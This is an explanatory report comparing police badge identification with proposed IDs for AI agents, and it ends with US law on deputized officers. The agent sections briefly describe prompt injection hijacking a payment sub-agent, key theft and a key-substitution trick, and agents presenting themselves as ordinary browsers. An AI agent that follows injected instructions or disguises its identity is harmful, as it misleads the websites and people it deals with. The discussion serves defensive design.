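None of these studies varied whether the public could see an officer's name or number. A police force could test this cheaply. Washington had to hand out its cameras in stages anyway, so the researchers kept costs down by building random assignment into the rollout. A force introducing numbers on riot helmets could likewise give them to randomly chosen squads first, then compare squads on uses of force, injuries to officers and the share of complaints that fail because nobody can identify the officer. The effect on failed complaints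 would probably be the easiest to detect, since it doesn't depend on officers changing their behaviour.

### The risks to officers

The U.S. government claims that badge rules endanger officers, and cites a steep rise in assaults as evidence. The Department of Homeland Security, which oversees ICE, counted 79 assaults on ICE officers between 21 January and 30 June 2025, compared with 10 in the same period of 2024. Colorado Public Radio examined federal court records later in 2025 and found that charges for assaulting federal officers had risen by about 25%.

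Both figures could be right, because the second also covers federal officers outside ICE. ICE also made many more arrests in 2025, which gave people more opportunities to resist. And an assault charge doesn't require an injury, since the federal offence includes forcibly resisting or impeding an officer.

Neither figure shows that identification puts officers in danger. Many ICE officers wore masks during those months, and assaults rose anyway. Someone who throws a bottle at an officer during a raid doesn't need to know the officer's name. Names matter more for later harassment, at home or online, which assault counts measure poorly. A more useful count would cover officers who were threatened or followed outside work and record how the culprit found them.

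In September 2025, for example, federal prosecutors charged three women with following an immigration officer home from work in Los Angeles and livestreaming the pursuit. If the allegation is true, this is the kind of harassment officers fear, but people can follow an officer's car without seeing a name badge.

Monitoring could also, in theory, make officers self-conscious and hesitant, and therefore easier to attack. Lum and colleagues found that officers with cameras faced 15.9% more assaults or resistance, but the confidence interval ran from a 4.9% decrease to a 41.3% increase, so the theory remains possible but unproven.

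Germany looks like a good place to test whether visible numbers lead to more attacks on officers, because only some states introduced them. A fair test would compare the change in attacks in Brandenburg, where the duty to wear them took effect in January 2013, with the change in states that had not adopted them. Looking only at Brandenburg before and after that date would be misleading. *GeVoRe DFG Abschlussbericht*, the final report of a German research project on attacks on police and rescue workers, notes that recorded violence against officers has risen steadily across the country since that year, so attacks in Brandenburg could have gone up even if the badges had no effect.

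### People who pretend to be officers

Anonymity also endangers the public by making officers easier to impersonate. If real officers arrive masked, in plain clothes and without an identification number, a robber can do the same and the victim has little reason to doubt him. In November 2025, WIRED reported on a bulletin in which the FBI warned that criminals had posed as ICE officers to commit robberies, kidnappings and sexual assaults. The FBI urged real officers to identify themselves clearly and to cooperate when people asked to verify their identity. That same month, the Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, sued California over its identification law.

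A visible badge doesn't stop a determined impostor, who can buy a convincing one. In June 2025 a gunman dressed as a police officer killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at their home. A badge number helps only if the person at the door can check it before opening, for instance by calling the police force. Even then, the force would need to confirm that the officer with that number was at that address, because an impostor can copy a genuine number.

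### Would numbers be safer than names?

A permanent number gives an officer little more privacy than a name in cities where anyone can look it up. In New York, a public website lists NYPD officers by shield number as well as by name, so anyone who can read a shield can find the officer's name within a minute. In 2023, campaigners in Los Angeles published the names, photographs and serial numbers of more than 9,000 officers, which the city had released under public-records law.

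A police force could instead issue a new number for each operation and keep the list confidential. Someone who photographed the number could use it in a complaint but not to find the officer's home. This would take more paperwork, and losing a list could make every officer at a protest untraceable. The NYPD would have struggled with such a system, since it couldn't say who had worn which helmet in 2020.

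Someone can recognise an officer's face or follow them home whether or not the officer wears a number, so these risks are not good reasons to leave it off. They call for other measures, such as letting officers keep their home addresses off public records.

### What a badge depends on

An officer's number is useful only if people can read it when they need it. A small metal badge may be clear enough at a traffic stop, but at a night-time protest it may be twenty metres away or behind a riot shield. The Civilian Complaint Review Board recommended displaying names and precinct numbers prominently on helmets and riot shields. It also wanted senior officers, who have no badge numbers, to wear their names and commands in large print.

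Someone must also keep an accurate record of which officer had each number. The board asked the NYPD to log who received each piece of riot gear, who drove each vehicle and who was temporarily in charge of whom. Several officers told investigators they did not know which superior had given them their orders. Without a record of who was in charge, an investigator might identify the officer who pushed a protester but not the commander who ordered it. Missing records become a bigger problem when the officers come from another force.

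Finally, identifying officers makes them accountable only if someone is willing to act on it. The board found misconduct by 146 officers, counting anyone with two upheld complaints twice. For 57 of them, it recommended penalties ranging from a reprimand to the loss of ten vacation days. The police commissioner, who makes the final decision on discipline, gave 18 of the 57 no penalty. The board recommended formal charges against the other 89, and 62 of those cases were still pending in January 2023. Amsterdam News (2023) reported that the heaviest penalty among the officers disciplined by early February was the loss of 15 vacation days, as part of a wider plea deal.

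The commissioner also took 13 of the 89 cases away from the board's prosecutors and imposed no discipline in nine of them. One of these concerned an inspector who arrested a bicycle delivery worker for breaking the curfew, although delivery workers were exempt and the man tried to show proof of his job on his phone. The board had video of the arrest and knew the inspector's name.

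## What should an AI agent's ID identify?

An agent ID is an identifier attached to an AI agent that people can link to information about the agent and to an accountable party. It could work much like a police badge, which shows a stranger the name of the officer's employer and a number that the employer can match to the officer.

The hard part is deciding what the ID should identify. A badge identifies one person, but an ID for the payment sub-agent in the conference booking could identify the AI model, the software product, one running copy of that product, the vendor that operates it, or the company at the top of the delegation chain.

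### Model, product, instance, operator or principal

*AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the identities of a trained model, a configured agent, a running process and a grant of delegated authority. It warns that confusing these leads to solutions that don't fit the problem. The table below adapts this list to the conference booking and adds the operator, because an injured person needs someone to sue.

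| What the ID names | In the conference booking | Useful for | Leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The AI model inside the payment software | Tracing a flaw to every product that shares it | Which product or copy acted |
| Product | The payment software, in a particular version | Deciding whether to admit that software to a site | Who was running it |
| Instance | The copy that made this booking | Stopping it, and finding its records | Who is liable |
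| Operator | The travel vendor | Complaints and legal claims | Whose task it was |
| Principal | The company, with the vendor in between | Enforcing the contract | Which software acted |

A model ID is the easiest to produce, because a developer can compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the model's file. But every agent built on the same release shares that hash, so the hotel couldn't use it to work out which of thousands of agents made the booking. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* adds that a dishonest operator can register one model, build a good reputation and then secretly run a different one. It proposes comparing an agent's behaviour with its past record as well as checking the code.

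A website can use a product ID to admit one company's shopping agent and turn away another's. An instance ID is better for stopping an agent or reconstructing what it did. If one of the vendor's thousand copies starts overbooking, the vendor will want to switch off that copy and keep the rest running. The hotel's lawyer needs the operator's legal name. The principal's name matters once the hotel tries to enforce the contract, although a name alone can't prove that the principal authorised $6,500.

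Services often can't yet distinguish an agent's actions from its user's, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The hotel's log would then show an ordinary customer signing in. Otsuka and colleagues cite a figure that only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having identities of their own. The rest run them on shared access keys (45.6%) or on credentials meant for people. A shared key doesn't show which agent used it, just as the NYPD's riot helmets in 2020 had legible numbers but no record of who was wearing them.

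### Where the idea came from

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed a unique identifier that would link an action to an AI agent and to its user, developer and deployer (roughly, its operator). Later that year, *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) worked out the idea in detail. The ID it describes consists of an identifier, which joins a code for the system to a code for the instance, and a set of attributes. The attributes can include safety documentation, a list of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this instance or were created by it.

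They define an instance narrowly, as roughly one chat session with one user. If the user regenerates an answer, a new instance begins, because the AI can later behave differently in the two versions of the conversation. An instance's ID is therefore much more specific than a badge number, which stays with an officer for years.

The links between parent and child instances matter most for layered delegation. Chan and colleagues imagine a user who starts an AI agent to run a telephone scam. The agent creates sub-agents, perhaps with several different operators, and each one places calls through a phone company, which records the sub-agent's ID with the call. When victims complain, the police can follow the links from the sub-agents to the original agent and then to the user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so the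 IDs might only save time here.

A user can also break the links by copying text by hand from one session into another, which leaves no record that the two are related. Someone who runs the software on their own computer may attach no ID at all. Partly for these reasons, Chan and colleagues recommended only limited experiments, in which services would still admit agents without IDs.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up, separates three functions that a single ID might seem to serve. Identity binding ties an agent or its actions to a legal person, much as a licence plate and a registry tie a car to its driver. Certification backs claims about the agent, such as which tools it can use. The agent ID identifies the instance and holds or points to the other information. Under this scheme, an ID can be genuine and still not lead to a legal person if no one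 has bound the agent or its actions to one.

As of November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would be practical at scale. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources the following spring and found that authentication was the most mature part, but that no single standard covered the whole life of an agent's identity. The working systems therefore do less than the 2024 proposal called for. Most help a website recognise an operator or a product.

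### Signed web requests, step by step

Each request to a website normally carries a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software making the request, such as "Chrome" or a search engine's crawler, but anyone can put any name there. Websites can also check whether a request comes from an internet address that the software's operator has published, but this is unreliable too, because many operators rent their addresses from cloud companies that serve other customers.

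Web Bot Auth replaces the typed name with a digital signature. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, by Meunier and Major (2026) of Cloudflare and Google, sets out the current version. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, has adopted the draft but not yet finished it. The operator makes signatures with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can use the matching public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

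In the conference booking it would work like this:

1. The vendor creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own website, say travelvendor.example.
2. The payment sub-agent prepares its request to the hotel's website and signs it with the private key. The signature covers the hotel's domain, the address of the vendor's published key, and the times at which the signature was made and will expire.
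3. The hotel's server reads that address in the request, fetches the public key from it and checks the signature. It can store the key for next time.
4. If the signature is valid, the hotel can apply its own rules to the address. It might admit the agent, limit how many requests it makes, or block it.

The vendor and the hotel need no earlier relationship, which makes the system practical for an agent that may visit thousands of sites.

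A valid signature proves that someone who holds a key published at travelvendor.example signed the request. Meunier and Major say it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. They leave delegation and the identity of human users out of the protocol. The hotel would learn nothing about the conference company or the $4,000 limit. It also might not learn which copy of the software acted, because the draft recommends but does not require a separate key for each automated client.

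The badge comparison also fails for the employer's name. A police department is easy to find, but anyone can register a domain for a few dollars, publish a key there and start signing, then switch to a new domain a week later. Meunier and Major accept this because they designed the protocol for honest operators who want sites to recognise them. A hotel can reasonably trust a domain it has dealt with for years, but it has much less reason to trust a signature from one it has never seen before.

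Signatures are also limited as evidence because, at a minimum, they cover the hotel's domain but not the content of the request. Someone who intercepted a signature could attach it to a different request to the same hotel until it expired. Meunier and Major recommend that signatures expire within 24 hours. This gap hardly matters when an agent is reading a web page, but the content of a booking request may include the number of rooms and the price. Unless the vendor also signed a digest of the content, the signature would not prove that its sub-agent had asked for $6,500 worth of rooms.

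### Payment networks and company registers

Someone other than the operator can vouch for an agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth. Visa approves agents before it lists their keys, so a merchant that checks a signature against Visa's list also learns that Visa has approved the agent. The signature shows whether the agent is browsing or trying to pay, and the agent can send data that help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment.

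This brings the merchant closer to the principal, because a bank already knows who holds the card. But the cardholder may be only an intermediate principal. If the payment sub-agent used the vendor's card, the scheme would lead the hotel only to the vendor.

The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) starts from the organisation instead. It oversees a worldwide register in which each organisation has a 20-character code, and anyone can look up the organisation's legal name and registered address for free. A verifiable version of the code is a credential that software can check. GLEIF approves the issuers, who check the organisation before giving it this credential. The organisation can then issue credentials to people who act for it and could, in principle, issue them to its AI agents too.

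The hotel's lawyer would probably prefer GLEIF's credential, since a claim form needs a legal name and an address, while the booking staff might prefer Visa's scheme because it helps the hotel get paid. Neither shows whether the booking was within the agent's limits. GLEIF's register also covers organisations rather than ordinary consumers, so a private shopper's agent would have to rely on its operator's credential.

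Other companies are building their own schemes. Rijo (2026), in *Experian's checks on AI shopping agents gain DataDome behavior monitoring*, reports that Experian, the credit bureau, has added behaviour monitoring to its checks on shopping agents, which suggests that it doesn't regard identity as enough. South warned a year earlier that proprietary ID systems would force developers to build the same connection repeatedly, and that each system would have its own security weaknesses. A small hotel is also unlikely to support four such systems.

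### How many agents identify themselves?

Few agents identify themselves in a way that a website can verify. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined the public documentation of 30 widely used agents up to the end of 2025. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent discloses by default that it is an AI. Seven published stable user-agent strings and internet addresses that a site could check. Six explicitly used user-agent strings resembling Chrome's, along with home or local internet addresses. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

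These counts describe what companies had written down. Staufer and colleagues didn't test the agents, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documentation suggests. The index also gives each product equal weight, regardless of how many users it has.

The best-known figure for actual traffic comes from Arkose Labs, which sells protection against bots and fraud. *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 97.7% of the agent sessions Arkose judged legitimate between July and September 2026 carried no verified disclosure of identity. The data came from banking, gaming, technology and travel sites that use Arkose's products.

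Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in a high number, and its definition is strict. *Personal AI Like Muse Is Already Your Customer* counts agents as self-disclosing only if they sign their requests, so an agent that gave its real name in a plain user-agent string would apparently fall within the 97.7%. Arkose also lists ChatGPT's agent mode among the agents that don't disclose, which is hard to reconcile with the index, though the two may describe different versions of the product.

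One company's choices can also substantially change the percentage of sessions that are undisclosed. Meta's personal agent, Muse, appears to websites as a Chrome browser, and Lagonsin reports that its sessions rose more than 30-fold in September while other agents' traffic stayed broadly flat. If Meta began signing Muse's requests, the percentage could fall sharply within weeks. Arkose linked none of Muse's sessions to an attack, so a missing signature is poor evidence of bad intent.

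Academic work supports the general picture but doesn't confirm the number. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) used unique strings planted on web pages to work out which visitors were supplying content to which chatbots. DuckDuckGo's chatbot fetched pages under its own declared name. Visits that supplied a chatbot called Solar appeared to come from Chrome, Safari, Firefox and Edge. Claude received content through a crawler belonging to the search company Brave, so a site owner reading the log would have seen Brave's name rather than Claude's. However, the paper studied chatbots looking up information, not agents making purchases.

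Websites can recognise agents without relying on what the agents disclose. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) sent six web agents to test sites between January and May 2026. They could distinguish every agent from human visitors and from the other agents by combining technical traces from the network connection, the request and the browser. But this kind of fingerprint only identifies which product visited, not which instance of it.

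A voluntary signature helps an honest operator whose name someone else is using. *FP-Agent* (2026) concludes that voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth are ineffective because some agents don't identify themselves, which is true if the aim is to catch every agent.

### False names and copied keys

Attackers already pose as AI agents. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an online marketplace received 414,210 visits in one week of October from software using the name of a popular consumer agent. All of the visits went to the sign-in page and returned errors. They came from attackers trying stolen usernames and passwords in bulk. Cequence, the security company that supplied the data, said there were about one and a half times as many of these visits as genuine agent visits it counted across five industries that week. In a separate case, Cequence's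 *AI Agent Impersonation* describes one attacker who posed as 32 different AI bots.

Pogorelec also reports the reverse case, in which a telecoms company noticed new traffic in September that looked like an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in, passed the extra security checks, reviewed bills and put devices in shopping carts. It was recognizable as automated because about 98% of it switched to a new browser version within 48 hours, as if one operator had updated many machines at once, whereas the company's human customers took about two weeks. Cequence judged the traffic automated but not malicious, and the company let it continue.

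Signatures would have helped the marketplace only if the real agent normally signed its requests. The marketplace could then have rejected unsigned requests made in the agent's name. If the real agent doesn't sign, a missing signature doesn't distinguish it from an impostor.

Where agents do sign, a signature is harder to fake than a badge, because an impostor can copy a badge number but can't sign with a public key. The weak point is theft of the private key, which Web Bot Auth has no way to revoke at once. The vendor can remove the matching public key from its website, but each site that has stored a copy will accept the thief's signatures until it next refreshes. If the hotel's server refreshed once a day, the thief could go on signing as the vendor for up to a day after the vendor removed the key.

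A website can also attribute a request to the wrong operator even when nothing has been stolen. An attacker publishes a key at their own address and visits the site, which stores the key. The attacker then signs a second request with the same key but gives the vendor's address. If the site looks up the key without checking which address it came from, the signature appears valid and the site attributes the request to the vendor. The vendor can't detect this, because the site never contacts the vendor. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to store each key with its address.

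Instance IDs can be duplicated, because an operator can copy software along with its credentials. Otsuka and colleagues argue that nobody can guarantee that an instance is unique without tying its identity to particular hardware. Even an uncopied ID can be misleading, because if hidden instructions in a malicious web page take over the payment sub-agent, it will keep producing valid signatures.

Chan and colleagues worried in their 2024 proposal that people who relied too heavily on IDs would accuse innocent users, who might lack the money or expertise to show what had gone wrong. They recommended that investigators never treat an ID as conclusive. The Bronx case, in which helmet numbers misled investigators, supports this advice.

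### Can websites use IDs to follow people?

An ID that helps an injured person find a principal could also help companies track other people who use agents. Flanagan gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. The agent's instructions would reveal all of this, far more than visits to a few airline websites would. A lasting ID would let services combine what each had seen.

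Chan and colleagues compared the risk to that of cookies, the small files that advertisers use to follow people between websites. They also pointed out that an operator's internal list matching IDs to customers would be valuable to thieves and overreaching governments.

People who use agents have a stronger claim to anonymity than police officers do. An officer exercises public power over someone who can't walk away, while a shopper's agent is usually asking for a price. In a sample of 281,627 agent visits that Pogorelec describes, also from Cequence, 85% only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. The 2024 proposal suggested requiring IDs mainly for actions with large effects, such as big financial transactions and contacting people. Such a rule would leave most visits anonymous.

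For the remaining visits, the usual answer is a pseudonym. Chan and colleagues (2025) stress that binding an agent to a legal identity doesn't mean publishing that identity. It might be visible only to authorised parties, for instance when someone takes legal action. The vendor could give its sub-agent one random number for the hotel and another for an airline, keeping a private record of both. The hotel could quote its number in a complaint, but it and the airline couldn't use their numbers to work out that they were dealing with the same customer. Fresh badge numbers for each police operation would work the same way.

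Pseudonyms protect people less well when other details, such as a delivery address or a payment card, identify them. They also work badly for someone who runs an agent at home under their own domain. Many customers share a large operator's signature, so it reveals little about any one of them, but every signature from a personal domain points to the same person. For this reason, Meunier and Major advise against tying keys to individuals. A small user might get more privacy by going through a large company, but would have to trust that company with the list.

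The list also has to last until someone needs it. Changing the numbers often and deleting old records helps protect privacy, but an injured person may take months to discover the harm and find a lawyer. If the vendor kept its records for only thirty days, a court order in the third month would come too late.

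## Whose officer is a deputy, and which remedies apply?

A badge shows who employs an officer, but not whose powers the officer was using. In the United States, the source of those powers can determine whether an injured person has anyone to sue. A city detective on a federal task force may carry a city badge and draw a city salary while making arrests under federal law. If a court treats the detective as a federal officer, the injured person can't bring the ordinary lawsuit against local police, and courts now rarely allow the equivalent lawsuit against federal officers.

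### How a local officer gets federal powers

Special deputation is the main route for criminal investigations. The Attorney General holds the power to deputize and has delegated it to the U.S. Marshals Service. A federal agency such as the FBI sponsors a local officer, the officer's own force agrees in writing, and the Marshals Service checks the application. Once sworn in, the deputy can make certain federal arrests, seek and execute warrants, and carry a firearm on federal business. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Special deputation* section requires every deputation to state its expiry date on its face.

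The Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, counted 1,663 Justice Department task forces in April 2026 (*DOJ Should Improve Training and Misconduct Guidelines for Nonfederal Task Force Officers*, 2026). The Marshals Service deputized about 25,000 state and local officers for such task forces between fiscal years 2021 and 2025. These deputations come up for renewal every three years. A federal supervisor directs the officers' daily work, but their state or local agency still employs them.

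Immigration enforcement has a separate system under 8 U.S.C. § 1357(g), usually called 287(g) after its section number in the Immigration and Nationality Act. ICE signs a written agreement with a local police force or sheriff, which nominates officers for ICE to train. The statute puts these officers under federal direction and supervision, and requires a written record of each officer's powers and how long they last. Training for the task force model, the broadest of the three, takes 40 hours, the Department of Homeland Security told NPR (2026). Once trained, task force officers can stop, question and arrest people for immigration violations during ordinary police work. The other two models cover people already in jail and the serving of immigration warrants.

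The programme has grown quickly. Kocher, in *ICE's 287(g) Enforcement Program Reaches 1,000 Active Agreements Across 40 States*, counts 135 agreements in January 2025. The total reached 1,959 by 15 June 2026, according to ICE's *Delegation of Immigration Authority Section 287(g) INA* (2026), and 2,123 by 10 July, according to Voidly's *Custody & enforcement accountability* (2026), which used ICE's own file. Some forces sign more than one agreement, so the July total represented 1,804 agencies.

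Ramm (2026) reports in *ICE's Task Force Model Grew From 522 to 2,067 Agencies* that ICE's website listed 2,067 agencies under the task force model alone by 1 December. If the counts for the other two models have held steady since June, the total is now above 2,700. A new Texas law set the same date as the deadline for sheriffs in counties with a jail to sign up. *Force Multiplied*, a study by Silveira and Rose (2026) for the advocacy group FWD.us, estimates that ICE has deputized more than 29,000 state and local officers, compared with the 11,600 deportation officers it employs itself.

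### Three kinds of lawsuit

Someone hurt by an officer in the United States has three main ways to seek money under federal law.

| | Section 1983 | Bivens | Federal Tort Claims Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is the defendant? | The officer, and sometimes the city or county | The officer | The United States |
| When does it apply? | The officer used state or local authority | The officer used federal authority | A federal employee did something that state law treats as a wrong, such as assault |
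| What is the main obstacle? | Qualified immunity | Courts accept almost no new claims | Exceptions for certain kinds of decision |

Section 1983, the usual basis for suing local police, applies only to people who act "under color of" state law. The phrase covers officers who abuse their power as well as those who follow the rules. In *Monroe v. Pape* (1961), Chicago officers who had ransacked a home without a warrant argued that they couldn't have been acting under state law because no state law allowed the search. The Supreme Court disagreed because the officers had misused a position the state gave them. An officer can still escape liability through qualified immunity, which applies unless earlier law had clearly established that the conduct was illegal.

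Congress never passed a matching statute for federal officers. The Supreme Court created a remedy itself in 1971, in *Bivens*, when it allowed a man to sue federal narcotics officers who had searched his home and arrested him without a warrant. The court extended that remedy to a congressional employee's sex discrimination claim in 1979 and to a claim over a prisoner's medical care in 1980, and has refused every extension since.

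*Holding Law Enforcement Accountable* (Vocatura, 2026) traces how little of *Bivens* is left. Under *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), a judge must reject a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress might be better placed to create it. An agency's internal complaints procedure can rule out a lawsuit, even though it pays the victim nothing. Small differences make a claim "new". In 2023 an appeals court rejected a claim about excessive force during a home arrest, much like the one in *Bivens*, partly because the officers were deputy marshals and not narcotics officers. In June 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear *Nielsen v. Watanabe*, a prison medical case, which may narrow *Bivens* further.

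The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA) makes the United States the defendant. A claimant must first file a claim with the responsible agency within two years. If the case goes to court, a judge decides it without a jury and cannot award punitive damages. The act exempts "discretionary functions", broadly meaning decisions that involve policy judgement. National Police Accountability Project's *State Regulation of ICE* (2026) cites case law acknowledging that courts have read this exception too broadly. Under the judgment bar, an officer can use a failed FTCA claim as a defence.

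### Federal for some purposes, local for others

Congress specified which remedies apply to immigration deputies. Paragraph 7 of § 1357(g), as reproduced by omb.report, treats a local officer using 287(g) powers as a federal employee only for compensation for the officer's own injuries and for tort claims under the FTCA. Paragraph 8 treats the officer as acting under federal authority when a court determines the officer's liability or immunity in a civil case under federal or state law.

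Suppose a county deputy trained by ICE stops a driver over a broken tail light, decides to arrest him on immigration grounds, and breaks the driver's wrist while handcuffing him. The county still pays the deputy and can discipline or dismiss him. If the deputy injures his back in the struggle, he can claim compensation as a federal employee would.

The driver can bring an FTCA claim against the United States for his wrist injury. Paragraph 8 blocks a section 1983 claim against the deputy, so the driver would have to sue the deputy under *Bivens*. An ordinary state-law assault claim wouldn't let him sue the deputy personally, because the tort provisions paragraph 7 refers to generally substitute the United States as defendant when an employee was doing their job.

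All this applies only if the deputy was using 287(g) powers. The traffic stop was county business, so if the deputy had no good reason to pull the car over, the driver could bring a section 1983 claim about the stop itself. A court might then have to decide when the deputy began acting as a federal officer, although his uniform, badge and car stayed the same. Paragraph 8 also mentions only the officer's liability, so the driver could argue that the county remains responsible for its own policies, for instance if it told deputies to stop cars on thin pretexts.

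Special deputation has no equivalent of paragraph 8, so judges have had to decide the status of specially deputized officers. The best-known decision comes from Minnesota.

### The Weyker cases

Heather Weyker was a St. Paul police officer who investigated sex trafficking. When the investigation became federal, the Marshals Service deputized her. In 2011 she was in Nashville, with a federal prosecutor in the room, when a witness called to say she had been in a fight in Minneapolis with several other young women, including Hamdi Mohamud, then a teenager.

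According to *Hamdi Mohamud v. Heather Weyker* (2025), a ruling by the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota, Weyker phoned the Minneapolis officer at the scene and introduced herself as a St. Paul police officer and a member of the task force. She falsely said she had information and documents showing that the women meant to intimidate a federal witness. The Minneapolis officer arrested Mohamud and the others for witness tampering, and Weyker signed an affidavit supporting federal charges, giving both of her titles. Mohamud spent about 25 months in custody before the government dropped the case.

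The wider investigation also collapsed. Vocatura reports that of the thirty people whom prosecutors indicted, only nine stood trial, and all nine won acquittals. Mohamud's own lawsuit for wrongful arrest never reached a jury. She sued Weyker under both section 1983 and *Bivens*, to cover either possibility, and lost them one at a time:

1. In 2018 a district court refused Weyker qualified immunity, according to Reason's *Minnesota Cop Who Fabricated a Sex-Trafficking Ring Won't Be Held Accountable*. The Eighth Circuit agreed that any reasonable officer would know not to mislead a colleague into arresting an innocent person.
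2. In 2020 the Eighth Circuit ruled out *Bivens*, but left Mohamud free to show that Weyker had used state authority.
3. In 2022, in a case brought by Mohamud's friend Ifrah Yassin, the same court held that Weyker had used only federal authority, which ruled out section 1983.
4. In July 2025 the court applied the Yassin decision to Mohamud.
5. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear her appeal.

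When Mohamud petitioned the Supreme Court earlier, the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government there, argued that she might still be able to use section 1983, according to the Institute for Justice's *Appellant Hamdi Mohamud's Brief* (2023). The institute, a law firm that represented her, counts more than two dozen lawsuits against Weyker, none of which succeeded, in *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Hamdi Mohamud's Case Against St. Paul Officer* (2026).

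The Eighth Circuit based its reasoning on what Weyker was doing and for whom. She was protecting a federal witness in a federal investigation, under federal supervisors, and had mentioned her task-force role on the phone. "State law had nothing to do with" it, in the court's words. Mohamud pointed to a document that named the St. Paul police as the task force's lead agency, but the court thought this made little difference because by then the investigation involved another state and several federal agencies.

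Mohamud also argued that Weyker could have used both kinds of authority at once. The court replied that even if this were possible in theory, the facts pointed to federal authority alone. In their agreements, two other task forces had expected that deputized officers could be sued under either *Bivens* or section 1983, but the court said those agreements didn't settle which of the two applied to Weyker.

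### King v. Brownback

James King lost his lawsuit on different grounds. In 2014, in Grand Rapids, Michigan, a city detective and an FBI officer on a joint fugitive task force mistook King, a college student, for a wanted man. They were in plain clothes, and when they took his wallet, he thought he was being robbed and ran. They tackled and beat him. Prosecutors charged King with assaulting the officers, but a jury acquitted him.

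King sued the United States under the FTCA and both officers individually. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, held that the detective had acted as a federal officer, even though the fugitive's arrest warrant came from the state. That ended the section 1983 claim, but the court allowed King to pursue the officers under *Bivens*.

The FTCA's judgment bar then blocked King's claims against the officers, because a judgment on a claim against the United States prevents a claim against the individual employee over the same events. The trial court had dismissed his FTCA claim because Michigan law would have protected the officers. In *Brownback v. King* (2021), the Supreme Court held that this dismissal counted as a judgment that could trigger the bar. On remand, the Sixth Circuit held that the bar applied even though King had brought all his claims in a single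 lawsuit. On 15 June 2026, the Supreme Court rejected another bid from King, which "effectively leaves him with no civil recourse" (Bloomberg Law, *College Student Beaten by Officers Denied Another High Court Bid*, 2026).

A claimant who adds an FTCA claim as a fallback may also lose the claim against the officer if the FTCA claim fails.

### Can a deputy use both authorities at once?

Other appeals courts mostly agree with the Eighth Circuit. Vocatura cites similar rulings from the First, Sixth and Seventh Circuits. In the Seventh Circuit's 1976 case, state officers kept their state badges, supervisors and pay cheques, but also had Justice Department credentials and took orders from federal supervisors. The court held that they had acted solely under federal authority. The Tenth Circuit, by contrast, accepts that a task-force officer can sometimes exercise state power.

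The majority's rule is sensible by itself. A city can't control what a federal supervisor orders its detective to do, so there is a case for holding the federal side responsible. In 1976 the label also harmed the victim much less, because *Bivens* was then a working alternative. The courts have since closed that remedy but kept the old rule about status.

Critics answer that deputization adds federal powers without removing state powers. NCLA (2024), a civil liberties group that supported Mohamud, says a deputized officer keeps the full authority of the local job. Vocatura goes further, arguing that such officers always act under state law because a federal agency can choose them only after a state has made them officers.

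This last argument goes too far. The Marshals Service can also deputize private guards for courtroom security, who have no state police powers, so federal power doesn't have to rest on state power. The facts of the phone call support the critics better. Weyker introduced herself as a St. Paul officer to the officer from the neighbouring city who made the arrest, and witness tampering is also a crime under Minnesota law. Her local job may have helped persuade him.

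Courts have recognized dual status in other contexts. In *Georgia v. Heinze* (2023), a U.S. District Court judge found that a state officer on a task force was acting as both a state and a federal officer when a fugitive was shot dead. The finding helped the defendants, who wanted to move their prosecution from state to federal court. The statute governing such moves sets a different test from section 1983, so the rulings don't strictly conflict. But under these rulings, victims seeking damages may be unable to rely on either role, even though deputies can claim both when facing prosecution.

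Congress could end the argument by amending section 1983 to cover deputized officers, as Vocatura proposes. The amendment would also have to address paragraph 8, or it would not cover immigration deputies.

### Who trains, supervises and disciplines deputies?

The courts' rule assumes that federal agencies are really in charge of the officers they deputize, but audits give reason to doubt how closely the agencies supervise them.

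The Justice Department Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Marshals Service's Special Deputation Authority* (2024) found that the Marshals Service relied on two officials and at most four contractors to handle special deputations. They processed 29,495 requests in four years. They approved staff of a local fire department who had no law enforcement authority, and officers even though their own forces had disclosed that the officers were under investigation. The service's written policy also described a broader power to arrest without a warrant than the statute allows.

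Some deputations also expired before they were renewed. At least 30% of the task-force officers who sought renewal may have had such a gap. Auditors tested 33 apparent gaps and confirmed 27. Some officers kept working during the gap, but the records were too inconsistent to show what they had done.

A gap in a deputation matters to the officer because the Justice Department may refuse to defend someone who had no federal authority at the time. A person the officer injured might also argue that, without a valid deputation, the officer had only state powers and so falls under section 1983. That argument might still fail in the Eighth Circuit, which considers whether an officer purported to perform federal duties. To make the argument, the claimant would need to see a form that the Marshals Service holds and doesn't make public.

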